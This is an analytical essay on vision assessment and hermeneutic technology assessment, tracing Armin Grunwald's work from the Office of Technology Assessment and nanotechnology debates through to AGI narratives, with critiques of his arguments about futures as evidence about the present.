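# Vision assessment and hermeneutic technology assessment of AGI narratives

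## Technology assessment and the problem of far-reaching visions

Vision assessment and hermeneutic (interpretive) technology assessment are two closely related ways of studying visions of the technological future. Researchers who use them ask what a vision contains, who promotes it, why it appeals to people now and what it changes in the present. They treat whether it will come true as a separate question, which they often think nobody can answer yet. Armin Grunwald, a German physicist and philosopher, developed much of the approach with colleagues in Karlsruhe, largely during debates about nanotechnology. The same questions arise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and about the hopes and fears that surround it.

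The approach comes from technology assessment (TA), research that advises parliaments, the public and engineers on the possible consequences of technologies and the options for dealing with them.

### From the US Congress to the Bundestag

The first institution of this kind was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) of the US Congress. President Nixon signed the act that created it in October 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the OTA's task was to give Congress early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new applications of technology, so that members could consider them when making laws.

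Technology assessors at first expected to rely on forecasting. Grunwald, in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, describes an early phase of "planning optimism", which assumed that technology would follow its own course, research would predict that course and its effects, and society would adapt in time. From the 1980s, assessors came to believe that people can shape a technology if they think early enough about its later effects, and they began to consider several possible futures instead of seeking a single forecast.

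The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, after 23 years, according to its farewell page, *The OTA Legacy*. Senate Republicans wanted to save money, and *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes their argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later took up some of the work. Sargent, who wrote the Research Service's history, counts 16 technology assessments by the Accountability Office between 2002 and 2019.

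The creation of OTA in the United States set off a debate in Germany in 1972 and 1973, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary assessors. *History of TA in the German Bundestag*, published by the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), lists a first motion for a German office in April 1973. Parliament did not agree on one until 1989, and TAB started work in 1990. The Bundestag chose a department of the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe to run it. That department became the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which holds the current contract to run TAB until August 2028.

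Grunwald first read about technology assessment in a newspaper report on the founding of TAB, as he recounts in the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026). He was 30, had a doctorate in theoretical physics, and was writing software for tasks like luggage handling at a new airport while studying philosophy on the side. He has led ITAS since 1999 and TAB since 2002, has held a chair in the philosophy and ethics of technology since 2007, and will retire in 2027. His theory of futures is therefore the work of someone who advises a parliament daily. Members of parliament choose the topics, and TAB's researchers study them independently and present alternative options with arguments for and against each, without telling members what to decide. Grunwald calls this the role of an "honest broker".

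### The dilemma of control

Advice from technology assessment has to come early to be useful, but that is when advisers know least. David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, gave the standard account of this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma or the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

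Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite the dilemma but few read what Collingridge proposed to do about it. Rather than rely on better prediction, he advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that still work tolerably after a mistake, and to watch for the point at which a technology becomes too entrenched to change. He thought a system of many small units was easier to correct than a few huge plants that depend on specialised and costly infrastructure. Genus and Stirling also point out that knowledge about similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when nobody yet understands the particular technology. How much this helps depends on whether the new technology resembles an older one, and the promoters of the most far-reaching visions tend to describe something without precedent.

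### Nanotechnology around 2000

Assessors of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, faced the early half of the dilemma in an extreme form. In 2002, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited a volume under the US National Science Foundation that included hopes for a "golden age" of world peace and universal prosperity before the end of the century. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in an essay that self-copying nanorobots might run out of control and destroy the living world (the "grey goo" problem), and that humanity might abolish itself through genetics, robotics and nanotechnology.

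*Nanofuturismus* (Coenen, 2004), an account by a member of TAB's staff, describes worries that campaigners might win a moratorium on nanotechnology research. In 2003 Prince Charles revived the argument in Britain by asking scientists to look into the possible dangers. When the Bundestag debated nanotechnology in May 2004, opposition speakers also feared that futuristic horror stories could endanger the whole field.

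Assessors could not forecast the outcomes of far-reaching visions, because there were no products to study and no past trends to extend. Scenarios, the usual substitute, did not work either. Researchers typically describe a best case, a worst case and business as usual, then look for policies that would work reasonably well in all three. This requires some grounds for judging which futures are possible. *Technikfolgenabschätzung als „Assessment" von Debatten* (Grunwald 2014) notes that the method has nothing to offer when the best case is paradise and the worst is the end of the world. *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Grunwald 2015) reports the same problem in the debates on human enhancement, synthetic biology and climate engineering.

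Around 2000, forecasts put the future market for nanotechnology products at enormous sums. Grunwald thinks the data were too limited and the future too open for such estimates, and he attributes them to a desire for numbers that look objective. He would study the forecasts as contributions to the debate, just as he would Joy's fears.

TAB had to address these issues in a report for parliament, which it finished in November 2003. Two of its ten chapters covered long-range visions. The report recommended studying whether the most famous visions were technically feasible and how much they had influenced the public's idea of nanotechnology. Coenen saw that the feasibility studies could end up promoting the visions they were meant to test, because most people would not follow a difficult technical report and might take from it only that scientists were seriously discussing the visions.

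Researchers could still investigate some questions about nanotechnology empirically, such as whether existing nanoparticles were harmful, and Coenen allows that such questions may have been more urgent than the visions. The excitement also passed. By the time of Grunwald's chapter *Understanding Nanotechnology* (2016), people mostly regarded the field as entirely normal, a special kind of materials science.

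### Five features of techno-visionary futures

Grunwald's name for the pictures that caused the trouble is techno-visionary futures. A techno-visionary future shows a society that a still-emerging technology has transformed, usually decades from now. Grunwald gives five features:

1. The picture concerns a time some decades ahead, and the changes in it are revolutionary for culture, human behaviour and individual lives as well as for technology.
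2. Scientific and technical progress appears as by far the most important force in society, and social change follows from it.
3. The authors are mostly scientists, science writers and research managers, though companies and campaigning organisations also produce such futures.
4. Milestones and roadmaps accompany the picture, to demonstrate that it is feasible and to set it apart from science fiction.
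5. Uncertainty is often high, and severe controversy follows.

The five features describe a genre in which people with scientific standing make very large claims that nobody can fully test at the time. A future with all five features could still come true, and the roadmaps give outsiders something to check before the distant date arrives.

Grunwald argues that claims of that kind should not be ignored, because a picture of the future can influence opinion, research agendas and political decisions even if it has no basis in fact. He is replying to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who recommended something close to ignoring speculative ethics about nanotechnology, and to the sociologist Arie Rip. Both worried that scholars were wasting effort and money on questions that might never matter. Grunwald supports his reply with cases, relying mainly on two.

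### The assembler and the breeder reactor

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about a nanorobot he called the molecular assembler. It would build whatever its owner wanted by taking atoms from its surroundings and putting them in place one at a time. It would also be able to copy itself. The idea spread well beyond engineering. In 2002 the reinsurance company Munich Re told its readers that Drexler believed assemblers could make steaks from grass and water.

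Nobody has built an assembler, and Grunwald, writing more than thirty years after Drexler's book, saw no technical progress towards one. He nevertheless credits the idea with considerable influence on the rise of nanotechnology as a field, on the public debate, on Joy's essay and on research funding. His main example is the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the flagship US public funding programme in the area, which used the phrase "Shaping the World Atom by Atom". He reads the phrase as a direct reference to Drexler.

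People outside Grunwald's institute agree that visions mattered in nanotechnology. Schummer and Baird (2004) wrote in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* that visions fuelled the field's rapid growth, and that some fifteen years earlier people would have called much of the same work synthetic chemistry or materials science. Schaper-Rinkel found in *The role of future-oriented technology analysis in the governance* that, in the United States, studies of nanotechnology's future served to create visionary concepts and to bring agencies, universities and other interested parties together.

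Drexler's part in this is harder to establish. Coenen grants his ideas only "some" influence on government programmes, chiefly in the 1990s. By 2003 Congress was distancing itself from them. Earlier drafts of a nanotechnology law had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, was feasible. The final text replaced this with "molecular self-assembly", which made the study pointless, and a spokesman for the nanotechnology industry was pleased that politicians were not taking Drexler seriously. The slogan also has a rival source. *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (Grunwald 2017; NEST is short for new and emerging science and technology) names a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman as another possible starting point of the debate. The case is therefore good evidence that visions helped to frame a funding programme, but it does not show how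 much Congress would have spent without them.

Grunwald also overstates one detail when he writes that scientific considerations proved the assembler unfeasible, citing a 2001 article by Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Coenen reports that Drexler and Smalley were still debating this in a chemistry magazine in the winter of 2003–04. Grunwald's argument does not need this claim, since the funding is real whether or not the assembler is possible.

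The second case is a fast breeder nuclear power station at Kalkar in western Germany. A fast breeder makes more fuel than it uses, and its supporters hoped to close the nuclear fuel cycle and obtain an almost endless supply of energy. Grunwald puts the cost of the Kalkar plant at about seven billion German marks. Public support for nuclear power in Germany fell during construction, especially after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The plant was complete in 1987 but never went into operation. The vision behind it still led to state subsidies and investment, demonstrations, and the growth of the movement against nuclear power.

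Kalkar failed in a different way from the assembler. Engineers built the reactor but politics stopped it, so its fate is little evidence of whether the vision was technically sound. Kalkar also looks much like any large project that goes wrong, because every investment in a new technology rests on some expectation about the future. Grunwald can fairly draw a narrower conclusion from it, that an expectation can absorb billions and divide a country without ever shaping the future it was about. The reactor was also a single very large plant, the sort of commitment that Collingridge had advised against.

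### The vocabulary of AGI

The visions of nanotechnology and of AI have common roots. Drexler studied under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Coenen places both men in a futurist movement with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the future they described, technology has overcome disease, ageing and even death, and robots and artificial intelligence have changed humanity's place in the world.

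Four terms recur in the debate about AI. AGI is an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, but definitions differ. Some writers require the full range of human thinking, others require only most work of economic value, and others stress the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, so experts can disagree about whether a given system is AGI. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best human minds in almost every field. The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many people who expect superintelligence count it among these risks.

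A parliament that hears about these visions is in roughly the position of the Bundestag in 2004, facing forecasts that range from paradise to extinction. It may have to decide on money and laws before anyone can show which forecasts are right. Grunwald proposes reading such futures as evidence about the present, and vision assessment is meant to make that reading systematic. Others answer that a warning of extinction is first of all a claim about the world, and that it matters a great deal whether the claim is correct. The disagreement raises the question of what anyone can learn from a vision whose truth nobody can yet check.

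## Grunwald's case for reading futures as evidence about the present

Grunwald argues that people can learn about themselves from visions of the future. People build these visions from what they know, want and fear today, and others adopt or oppose them for their own reasons. An analyst can study all this now, without waiting to see whether a vision comes true. Grunwald gives two arguments for this idea. The first is about time and applies to every statement about the future, including tomorrow's weather forecast. The second applies only when reliable knowledge is scarce, and it supports a more limited conclusion.

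### An argument about time

Grunwald begins with the common phrase "shaping the future", which he considers misleading. His example is the German energy system of 2025, which was still some years away when he wrote. People could only change something in their own present and hope it would have the intended effects on that future system. His reasoning has four steps.

1. The past and the future exist only in the present, as memories and expectations. Grunwald takes this from the Christian philosopher Augustine of Hippo, who wrote around the year 397 that there are really three times: a present of things past, a present of things present and a present of things future. Grunwald's own term for this is the immanence of the present. Forecasters cannot step outside their own time any more than other people can.
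2. A picture of the future is a different thing from the state of the world when the date arrives. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called the picture a present future and the later state of the world a future present. Researchers can collect and compare present futures. They cannot observe a future present, and they cannot deduce it by logic from what they know now.
3. People make present futures, and they make them for purposes. They may want to give orientation, fascinate an audience, win research money, alert the public or serve a partisan interest. They also choose what goes into the picture and how the parts fit together.
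4. Anyone who analyses those purposes and choices learns about the people behind them. Grunwald writes that such an analysis "hardly tells us anything about the future". What it reveals is our own habits, half-conscious worries, unspoken hopes and fears, and their roots in our culture.

People create visions of the future deliberately, so an analyst can ask about their makers. Grunwald asks who the authors are, which networks and pressure groups they belong to, what they think of technical progress in general, and why they designed this particular future. Historians ask similar questions about a royal proclamation, which was also written for a purpose.

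Grunwald's conclusion is about "ourselves", but one engineer's vision is evidence mainly about that engineer. To extend the inference from authors to society, he also relies on the fact that visions compete for attention. Many find no audience and disappear, while others last because people keep adopting or opposing them. For example, he notes that the promises of spaceflight have regularly failed, yet stories of human settlements on Mars still fascinate people and bring in research money. This lasting appeal is evidence about the public, but an analyst who wants to use it has to study the audience as well as the text.

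### Six ingredients

Grunwald also lists what authors put into a future. The list runs roughly from the best supported ingredients to the least.

1. Established knowledge, which meets the standards of a discipline such as engineering or economics.
2. Estimates that go beyond present knowledge but have some support in it, for example of population change, energy needs or the speed of technical progress.
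3. Values and expectations about how society, or people's relations with technology and nature, ought to be.
4. "All else equal" conditions, meaning assumptions that certain things will carry on without disruption.
5. Ad hoc suppositions, which the authors take as given without support from knowledge. One of Grunwald's examples is that Germany's decision to give up nuclear energy will remain in force.
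6. Utopian ideas, speculation and science fiction, in which everything could be different.

The finished picture usually hides this mixture, and Grunwald wants analysts to separate its parts. He mentions forecasts of pupil numbers ten years ahead, which help officials plan schools and hire teachers. Such a forecast contains much established knowledge, since many of the children are already alive. It also contains an "all else equal" assumption about families moving in and out. A picture of a society that has abolished death contains much less established knowledge.

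Breaking futures down into their components also shows what people disagree about. Two groups may share values but disagree about how fast a technology will advance, which research can help resolve. More data will not resolve a disagreement over values between groups that already accept the same data.

Sorting supported assumptions from unsupported ones takes expertise, because an assumption that looks arbitrary may have good grounds that its author did not state. Grunwald's other example of an unsupported supposition is that no comet will devastate the Earth, but astronomers can estimate how rare such impacts are.

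### Prediction, scenarios and interpretation

Studies of the future can guide decisions in three ways, which Grunwald calls modes of orientation. The mode that applies depends on how much the available futures agree.

Prediction works where researchers have causal or statistical knowledge good enough for their accounts of the future to converge. Decision-makers then take the forecast as given and look for the best choice under it. Grunwald thinks politicians and the media expect this far too often. The method derives the future from present knowledge, and then the optimal decision from that future. If both steps worked perfectly, an algorithm could make the decision and nothing would remain for politics. Users of forecasts must also separate the developments that will happen anyway from those that people can influence, and they seldom justify where they draw the line. Grunwald expects prediction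 to fail on the social questions where people most want it. He compares it with the weather forecast, which is most reliable in settled conditions, when hardly anyone needs it.

Scenarios are suitable when possible futures differ but stay within a corridor of plausible developments. In Grunwald's example, studies of world energy demand in 2050 differed by factors of two to four, but researchers still had arguments for excluding the most extreme figures. Advisers can then look for what Grunwald calls robust strategies, which work throughout the corridor. The variety of scenarios is also politically useful because it reminds people that they can ask which future they want as well as which one they are heading towards.

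Interpretation is for cases in which people cannot agree on a corridor of plausible futures. If the premises behind the competing futures contradict each other, no sensible advice follows from them, and politicians can pick whichever future suits a decision they have already taken. Grunwald calls this an ideological use of the future. Advisers can still clarify terms, uncover assumptions and explain why the futures differ so much. A parliament will not learn which future to expect, but it can hold a better informed debate about what its members and their voters want.

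Grunwald admits that sets of futures fall on a continuum between agreement and complete divergence, and that deciding where a set belongs requires a separate assessment. Counting opinions would not be enough, because a few determined dissenters can make a well-supported claim look contested, and a whole profession can agree on a mistake. Assessors have to examine the reasons behind each picture of the future and how well the evidence supports it.

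### The consequentialist loop and its hermeneutic extension

Technology assessment usually follows what Grunwald calls the consequentialist loop. Assessors start in the present, with a technology and a decision that someone has to make. They consider the consequences the technology might have, judge whether those would be desirable or acceptable, and return to the present with advice. The field's German name, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, contains the word for consequences.

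Grunwald applies the argument about time to this loop and concludes that all of it takes place in the present, since the consequences in the middle of it are images that assessors have constructed. He thinks his colleagues readily accept this but find it harder to accept that a decision based on their advice changes only the present, and that its later effects remain an expectation. He admits that he, too, keeps talking about shaping the future.

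Assessors can still think ahead on this view, but the loop breaks down when they know too little about the consequences to have anything to evaluate. In the interview that Grunwald and Frigo published in 2026, Grunwald traces his change of view to two debates. The first was the climate debate about thirty years earlier, which was caught between prediction and precaution. The second was the debate about nanotechnology, where the established method "simply did not work". He wrote on vision assessment from about 2005 and took roughly ten more years to develop the hermeneutic approach.

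He set it out in an article in 2014 and in a book, *The Hermeneutic Side of Responsible Research and Innovation* (Grunwald 2016). Responsible research and innovation is a policy approach that tries to bring ethical and social concerns into research while it is still going on. The book is about what this can mean when little or no valid knowledge of the consequences is available. Grunwald proposes to study stories about the future for what they mean to people now, which adds several questions to the assessor's list:

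- What is at stake, ethically, culturally and socially, in a new development? Does it change basic relations, such as those between people and technology or people and nature?
- How does a scientific result acquire this significance, and what part do visions of the future play?
- How do people communicate and dispute such meanings? Which language, films or works of art do they draw on, and what does their choice reveal?
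- Why do people discuss the development in this way when they could discuss it in another?
- How do people see their own place in history? Do they picture the future as something they can shape or as something that will happen to them?

Grunwald devotes the book's opening chapter, *What Makes New Science and Technology Meaningful to Society?*, to the question of significance, which is the least familiar of these. A laboratory breakthrough starts a public debate only when somebody connects it with a story about people's lives. *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* gives the example of the geneticist Craig Venter, who presented synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, as a solution to the world's energy problem. People can likewise present technologies for enhancing human abilities as a way to make up for unfair natural differences, or as a way to beat others to the best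 jobs. The choice of story affects what people later count as an opportunity or a risk.

Grunwald describes the debate over a technology's meaning as a hermeneutic circle, a term he takes from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Someone proposes a meaning for the technology, others criticise or change it, and the new understanding becomes the starting point for the next round. He believes the first proposal has outsized influence because later speakers can usually alter it only gradually. He therefore wants to hold people responsible for the meanings they give a technology today, as well as for its later consequences.

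Grunwald's example of nanotechnology only partly supports the thesis that the first proposal is influential. Drexler's assembler may have set the terms of the early debate, but most people later came to see the field as ordinary materials science, so an early story can apparently lose its influence within a few decades.

### Early, middle and later stages

Grunwald also ties the choice of method to a technology's stage of development, in a scheme that grew out of the nanotechnology debate. He explains in Grunwald and Frigo that assessors usually lack reliable knowledge of consequences at an early stage, so they should use vision assessment and hermeneutic technology assessment. They use these methods to clarify concepts, work out what is really new and prepare for later studies, but do not yet assess the technology itself. At a middle stage, products and fields of application become clearer,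 and scenarios become useful for policy advice. At a late stage, when engineers and companies are discussing roadmaps and specific designs, assessors can analyse whole systems and help to build ethical values into the design.

Grunwald thinks this makes the dilemma of control less daunting. The dilemma is a choice between acting too early and acting too late, but in practice assessors nearly always work somewhere in between, with whatever knowledge they have. Regulators face concrete questions, such as whether companies should use nanoparticles to keep food fresh, but what "human enhancement" means is a conceptual question, and answering it will not tell a minister which law to pass. Grunwald insists that the more speculative the consequences are, the less they can guide political decisions.

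Eline de Jong, a University of Amsterdam researcher who draws on Grunwald's work, presents a more detailed scheme in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025). She uses the nine technology readiness levels, a scale from basic research to market launch that NASA originally devised. At levels 1 to 3, she recommends examining visions and concepts. At levels 4 to 6, studies of likely outcomes become feasible and should increasingly accompany that work. From level 7, the assessment should focus mainly on outcomes, because the technology is in real use or about to be.

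De Jong's main example also shows how a stage criterion can mislead. She places quantum computers at levels 1 to 3, where she considers most studies of outcomes premature. Yet she warns that large quantum computers could undermine current security protocols, and that making the technology easy to adapt later would not fully remove this danger. People can therefore know something important about an early technology's effects because they understand what it would be able to do. Conversely, power stations and electricity grids are mature technologies, but energy scenarios still diverge widely. Maturity is a rough guide to how much anyone knows, and better information about a specific effect should override it.

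Fast technologies pose a different problem for the scheme. Digital tools and global competition shorten innovation cycles, while assessors need time to analyse, consult and weigh alternatives. Grunwald fears that assessment could always come too late. He calls this the ultimate victory of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt, though he adds that he is not predicting it. His scheme assumes that each stage lasts long enough for assessors to do that stage's work. If a technology goes from laboratory to mass use within a year or two, they may need all the methods at once. He does not discuss this possibility, and it matters for whether AI still counts as early-stage.

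Frigo also asks what it means to think in a world dominated by AI. Grunwald answers hermeneutically, by examining the question. He says that AI has no will or intentions and only calculates, and that people attribute dominance to it when they trust its results and hand over their own decisions. He adds that talk of AI's dominance hides the companies and other people who steer its development. An interpreter can support this last point with examples, because it concerns how people speak. But no study of how people speak could establish that AI has no intentions and cannot take control, because that is a claim about the technology.

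Grunwald similarly doubts that AI could do technology assessment. He argues that it could only simulate it, partly because no data from the future exist. AI can therefore only extend patterns in old data, whereas people can think without such data or even against them. He cites Augustine here, but the argument about time does not support this contrast, since people have no data from the future either. If people can imagine something new with present materials, the immanence of the present does not rule out a machine doing so. Grunwald's other reasons do not depend on time. A proper assessment includes the citizens and interest groups that a technology affects, and others must be able to trace how the assessors reached their results, which he thinks AI systems do not allow. He still welcomes AI as a tool for human assessors.

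### History and weather forecasts

History tests the argument about time, because something that exists only in the present can be good evidence about another time. The past is also absent, as Grunwald himself says, and people reconstruct it in the present. A historian of a medieval famine draws conclusions from tax rolls, graves and tree rings that exist now, and other historians can show that some of those conclusions are wrong. The resulting book reveals something about its author and the time of writing, but it also contains knowledge of the famine.

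A defender of Grunwald could point out that the famine left traces and the future has left none. This does make forecasting harder than history, but the future has causes in the present. Grunwald quotes Augustine's point that people who foresee events do not see the events themselves, but may see causes and signs that already exist. Someone who sees the first light, for example, can predict the sunrise. How reliable a sign is depends on how well people understand its connection with what follows, and they understand that connection far better for sunrises than for societies.

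Weather forecasts show the difficulty more clearly. Monday's forecast for Tuesday is a present future in every respect. It exists on Monday, and people made it for a purpose from data, models and assumptions. On Tuesday anyone can check it. Over many days, it should rain on about seven of every ten days for which a forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain. Forecasts are commonly scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The 70 per cent forecast then scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a low average over many days is a sign of skill. People can learn something about tomorrow, as well as about the meteorologists, from a forecast with a good record.

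In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, from the mid-1990s, Grunwald argued that the only way to find out whether a forecast is correct is to wait, and by then the decision has usually been made. No one can establish beforehand how reliable a forecast is, either. Calling a forecast 80 per cent reliable is making another forecast, whose reliability is equally open to question, and so on without end.

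This regress shows that no forecast is guaranteed, but not that all forecasts are equally uncertain. It would apply even to a prediction that the sun will rise. People who rely on a good track record assume that the future will resemble the past in relevant ways, but people make the same assumption whenever they cross a bridge. Grunwald does not apply the regress to every prediction. In the same paper, he accepts predictions from known laws and says that some consequences of a machine follow necessarily from its design and can be tested in a laboratory. He also expects that well-founded predictions would usually be more accurate than unfounded ones.

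Grunwald nevertheless wanted assessors to judge forecasts by their justification instead of their reliability. A fortune-teller may be right, but other people cannot examine the reasons for the prediction, so they can only believe it or disbelieve it. When a forecast comes with reasons, opponents can dispute them, which matters in a democracy. This is a good rule for public debate, but accuracy still matters, because people have little cause to prefer reasons that make a forecast no more likely to be true.

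The early paper supports Grunwald's case better than the appeal to Augustine does, because it gives reasons specific to social change for treating visions of technology differently from weather forecasts. To prove a law about how something develops, researchers must recreate the starting conditions and see the same result again. They cannot do this with societies, because people learn. Most technologies enter a society only once, so there is no long series of similar cases. People may also respond to a forecast in ways that make it come true or fail, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather.

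Even so, a forecast that people act on can contain knowledge. In 1962 Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* described a future in which pesticides such as DDT had killed the birds. The book helped bring about an effective ban on DDT, and that future did not come true. Grunwald uses the case to show that an extrapolation can shape the present without conveying anything certain about a future present. But Carson's warning was useful because she described what would happen if the spraying continued. Regulators needed to know whether DDT harmed birds, and they could not learn that from the hopes and fears of 1962. Grunwald grants that Carson started from a serious observation. His own description of technology assessment in Grunwald and Frigo fits the case better. There, the results are chains of "if" and "then", and society decides which "if" to bring about. Such a statement can be true of the world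 even if its condition is never met.

### A strong claim and a conditional one

Grunwald's texts contain two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that futures are evidence only about the present. The conditional claim is that they are evidence mainly about the present when we lack reliable knowledge of a technology's consequences.

Some of his sentences sound like the strong claim. In the essay on shaping the present, he writes that people who discuss cyborgs are "not talking about whether and how these developments will really occur" but about how they imagine and judge them now. He also says that extrapolated trends reveal no truth about the future. *Hermeneutic technology assessment* (Mehnert and Grunwald, 2024) bases the approach on "the lack of direct access to the future", which affects every forecast, including those that work well. The paper also calls hermeneutic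 assessment a "correction and extension" of the consequentialist kind, and the word "correction" suggests that something was wrong with asking about consequences in the first place.

His programme as a whole supports the conditional claim. The 2016 book is explicitly about cases with little or no valid knowledge. He reserves interpretation for early stages of development and for futures that diverge too widely for prediction or scenarios. He counts estimates supported by present knowledge among the components of a future, and accepts that a forecast of pupil numbers can help with hiring teachers. In *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* he still calls responsibility for future consequences necessary, though insufficient. He edited *Hermeneutics, History, and Technology* (2023) with Nordmann, the critic of speculative ethics, and the philosopher Martin Sand. The publisher's description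 presents the approach as a route to self-understanding that also permits normative assessment of technological promises.

The conditional claim is more defensible, but it also requires more work. Before an analyst can set aside whether a vision will come true, somebody has to show that the relevant knowledge is missing. The analyst cannot show this through interpretation. It takes people who know the technology and can say which of the vision's claims have support. De Jong accepts this when she writes that studying visions necessarily includes assessing the quality of their claims, including technical feasibility.

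The answer may also differ between parts of a vision. A forecast of AGI might combine a measured trend in computing power, an estimate of how long the trend will last, a guess about what the resulting machines could do, and a conviction that people ought to build them. Engineers and economists can test the trend and argue about the estimate. The conviction calls for the kind of questions Grunwald asks. Given his own list of ingredients, it would be a mistake to treat the whole forecast as speculation because one part is speculative.

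A lack of knowledge is also not evidence that a vision is false. If nobody can say how likely an event is, its probability might be tiny or considerable, and the motives of the people who talk about it are no guide to which. De Jong notes that even an improbable scenario may deserve serious attention when its possible impact is vast. Grunwald's criterion concerns how much people know and does not account for the size of the possible harm, so a parliament cannot use it to decide when a poorly understood danger is grave enough to act on.

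## Vision assessment: how visions are analysed, evaluated and used

Vision assessment is the working method that goes with Grunwald's argument. Researchers use hermeneutic assessment mainly to study what a vision of technology means to people now. In vision assessment, they also study what people do with the vision in laboratories, ministries and markets. *Vision Assessment* (Frey, Dobroc and colleagues, 2022), the Karlsruhe group's account of the method, cites an English-language discussion paper by Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019). That paper distinguishes how a society expresses itself in the futures it imagines from the effects those futures have in society. Vision assessment overlaps a good deal with hermeneutic assessment, and the Karlsruhe group describes it as hermeneutic in design.

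### From guiding visions to a research group

In 2000 John Grin and Grunwald edited an early volume on the method, *Vision Assessment: Shaping Technology in 21st Century Society*. It was close to German research of the 1990s on guiding visions (*Leitbilder*), the shared images that engineers have in mind when they design something new. Those researchers found that a common image, such as the typewriter, could align a design team's expectations. They also hoped to steer innovation by supplying better images. Sand and Schneider (2017) report in *Visioneering Socio-Technical Innovations* that there is hardly any proof this worked.

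The nanotechnology study for the Bundestag then gave assessors a practical reason to develop the method, and by 2007 Grunwald had divided it into three steps. Many projects at his institute dealt with visions in these years, but Frey and colleagues write that each team borrowed concepts and methods from the humanities and social sciences based on its members' skills. A group at the institute has worked on visions since 2012, and in 2014 the institute started a basic research project to build an approach that other assessors could apply.

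The group soon concluded that reading documents was not enough. Politicians, companies and journalists had responded to Drexler's assembler without having to believe in it literally. Frey and colleagues still call a realistic evaluation of a vision's promises indispensable, but they argue that researchers cannot learn anything about the vision's influence from it and have to study that separately.

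### Grunwald's three steps

Grunwald's steps of vision assessment are analysis, evaluation and management. The vision of in vitro meat, which is meat grown from animal cells, can illustrate them. Ferrari and Lösch (2017) studied this vision for other purposes in *How Smart Grid Meets In Vitro Meat*, but their material fits these steps.

1. **Analysis** starts from the texts, pictures and speeches in which people present a technology that does not exist yet. The analyst separates claims about facts from claims about values, looks for premises that nobody states, and asks where the vision comes from and how people use it in public debate. The result is an account of the meaning they give to the technology. Enthusiasts for in vitro meat, for example, present it as an ethical innovation that will spare animals.
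2. **Evaluation** takes this account and examines the assumptions in it, both about what is known and about what is good. The result is a judgement on which assumptions have support and which are open to dispute. Ferrari and Lösch note that enthusiasts often claimed benefits for animals without mentioning the serum in which laboratories grew the cells. It came from calf foetuses, and obtaining it was painful for the calves. Scientists were looking for a substitute at the time.
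3. **Management** starts from that judgement and from a decision that someone has to make. Assessors advise politicians and the public on how to handle the vision, so that nobody mistakes it for a forecast. The result should be a better informed debate. The campaign group Sentience Politics had asked the German government to pay for research on in vitro meat. An adviser could have told ministers that the benefit to animals depended on replacing the serum.

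The analysis also has to sort technologies by how far they have been developed. Ferrari, Coenen and Grunwald (2012), in *Visions and Ethics in Current Discourse on Human Enhancement*, observe that ethical debates often mix existing applications with technologies in development and far-reaching visions. Concerns about a pill that students already take need different evidence from concerns about one that nobody has invented.

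The Karlsruhe book is inconsistent about what evaluation covers. Its introduction requires promises to be checked realistically against the state of research, but in a later chapter Alexandra Hausstein writes that vision assessment does not examine whether a particular future is feasible or desirable. The in vitro meat case supports the introduction's position. The use of serum is a fact about the technology, and an analyst who studied only the enthusiasts' hopes would have had no reason to look for it.

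### The smart grid as a shared idea

Since 2014 the Karlsruhe group has treated visions as part of what it calls socio-epistemic practices, in which people produce new knowledge and new ways of working together at the same time. An experiment with electricity grids in Germany is one of the group's main cases.

Germany was replacing large power stations with wind and solar plants, many of which are small and far apart and whose output varies with the weather. Engineers had proposed since the 1990s that a "smart grid" could cope with this by using information technology to balance supply and demand automatically, for instance by storing energy in electric cars and cold stores. The federally funded programme E-Energy tested the idea between 2007 and 2013 in several regions, with different equipment and partners in each.

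Andreas Lösch, in his chapter of the book by Frey and colleagues, identifies four functions that the vision had in these experiments:

1. It linked the present with an imagined future. Participants could describe the unsteady supply of renewable power as a problem with a solution, and each region could adapt the solution to its own conditions.
2. It gave them something to talk about. Power companies, information technology firms, consumers and trade associations had different interests and vocabularies, and the vagueness of the idea left room for each of them to interpret it.
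3. It helped them to coordinate. Partners who would not otherwise have worked together could fit their contributions to a common goal.
4. It motivated them to take part. Established power companies saw new markets, and newcomers saw a profitable role for themselves.

Roles changed during the experiments. Households that had only bought electricity became "prosumers", who also produce it, and information technology firms became central to the system. Lösch concludes that the shared idea made this cooperation possible and that participants learned through it what a different energy system would require.

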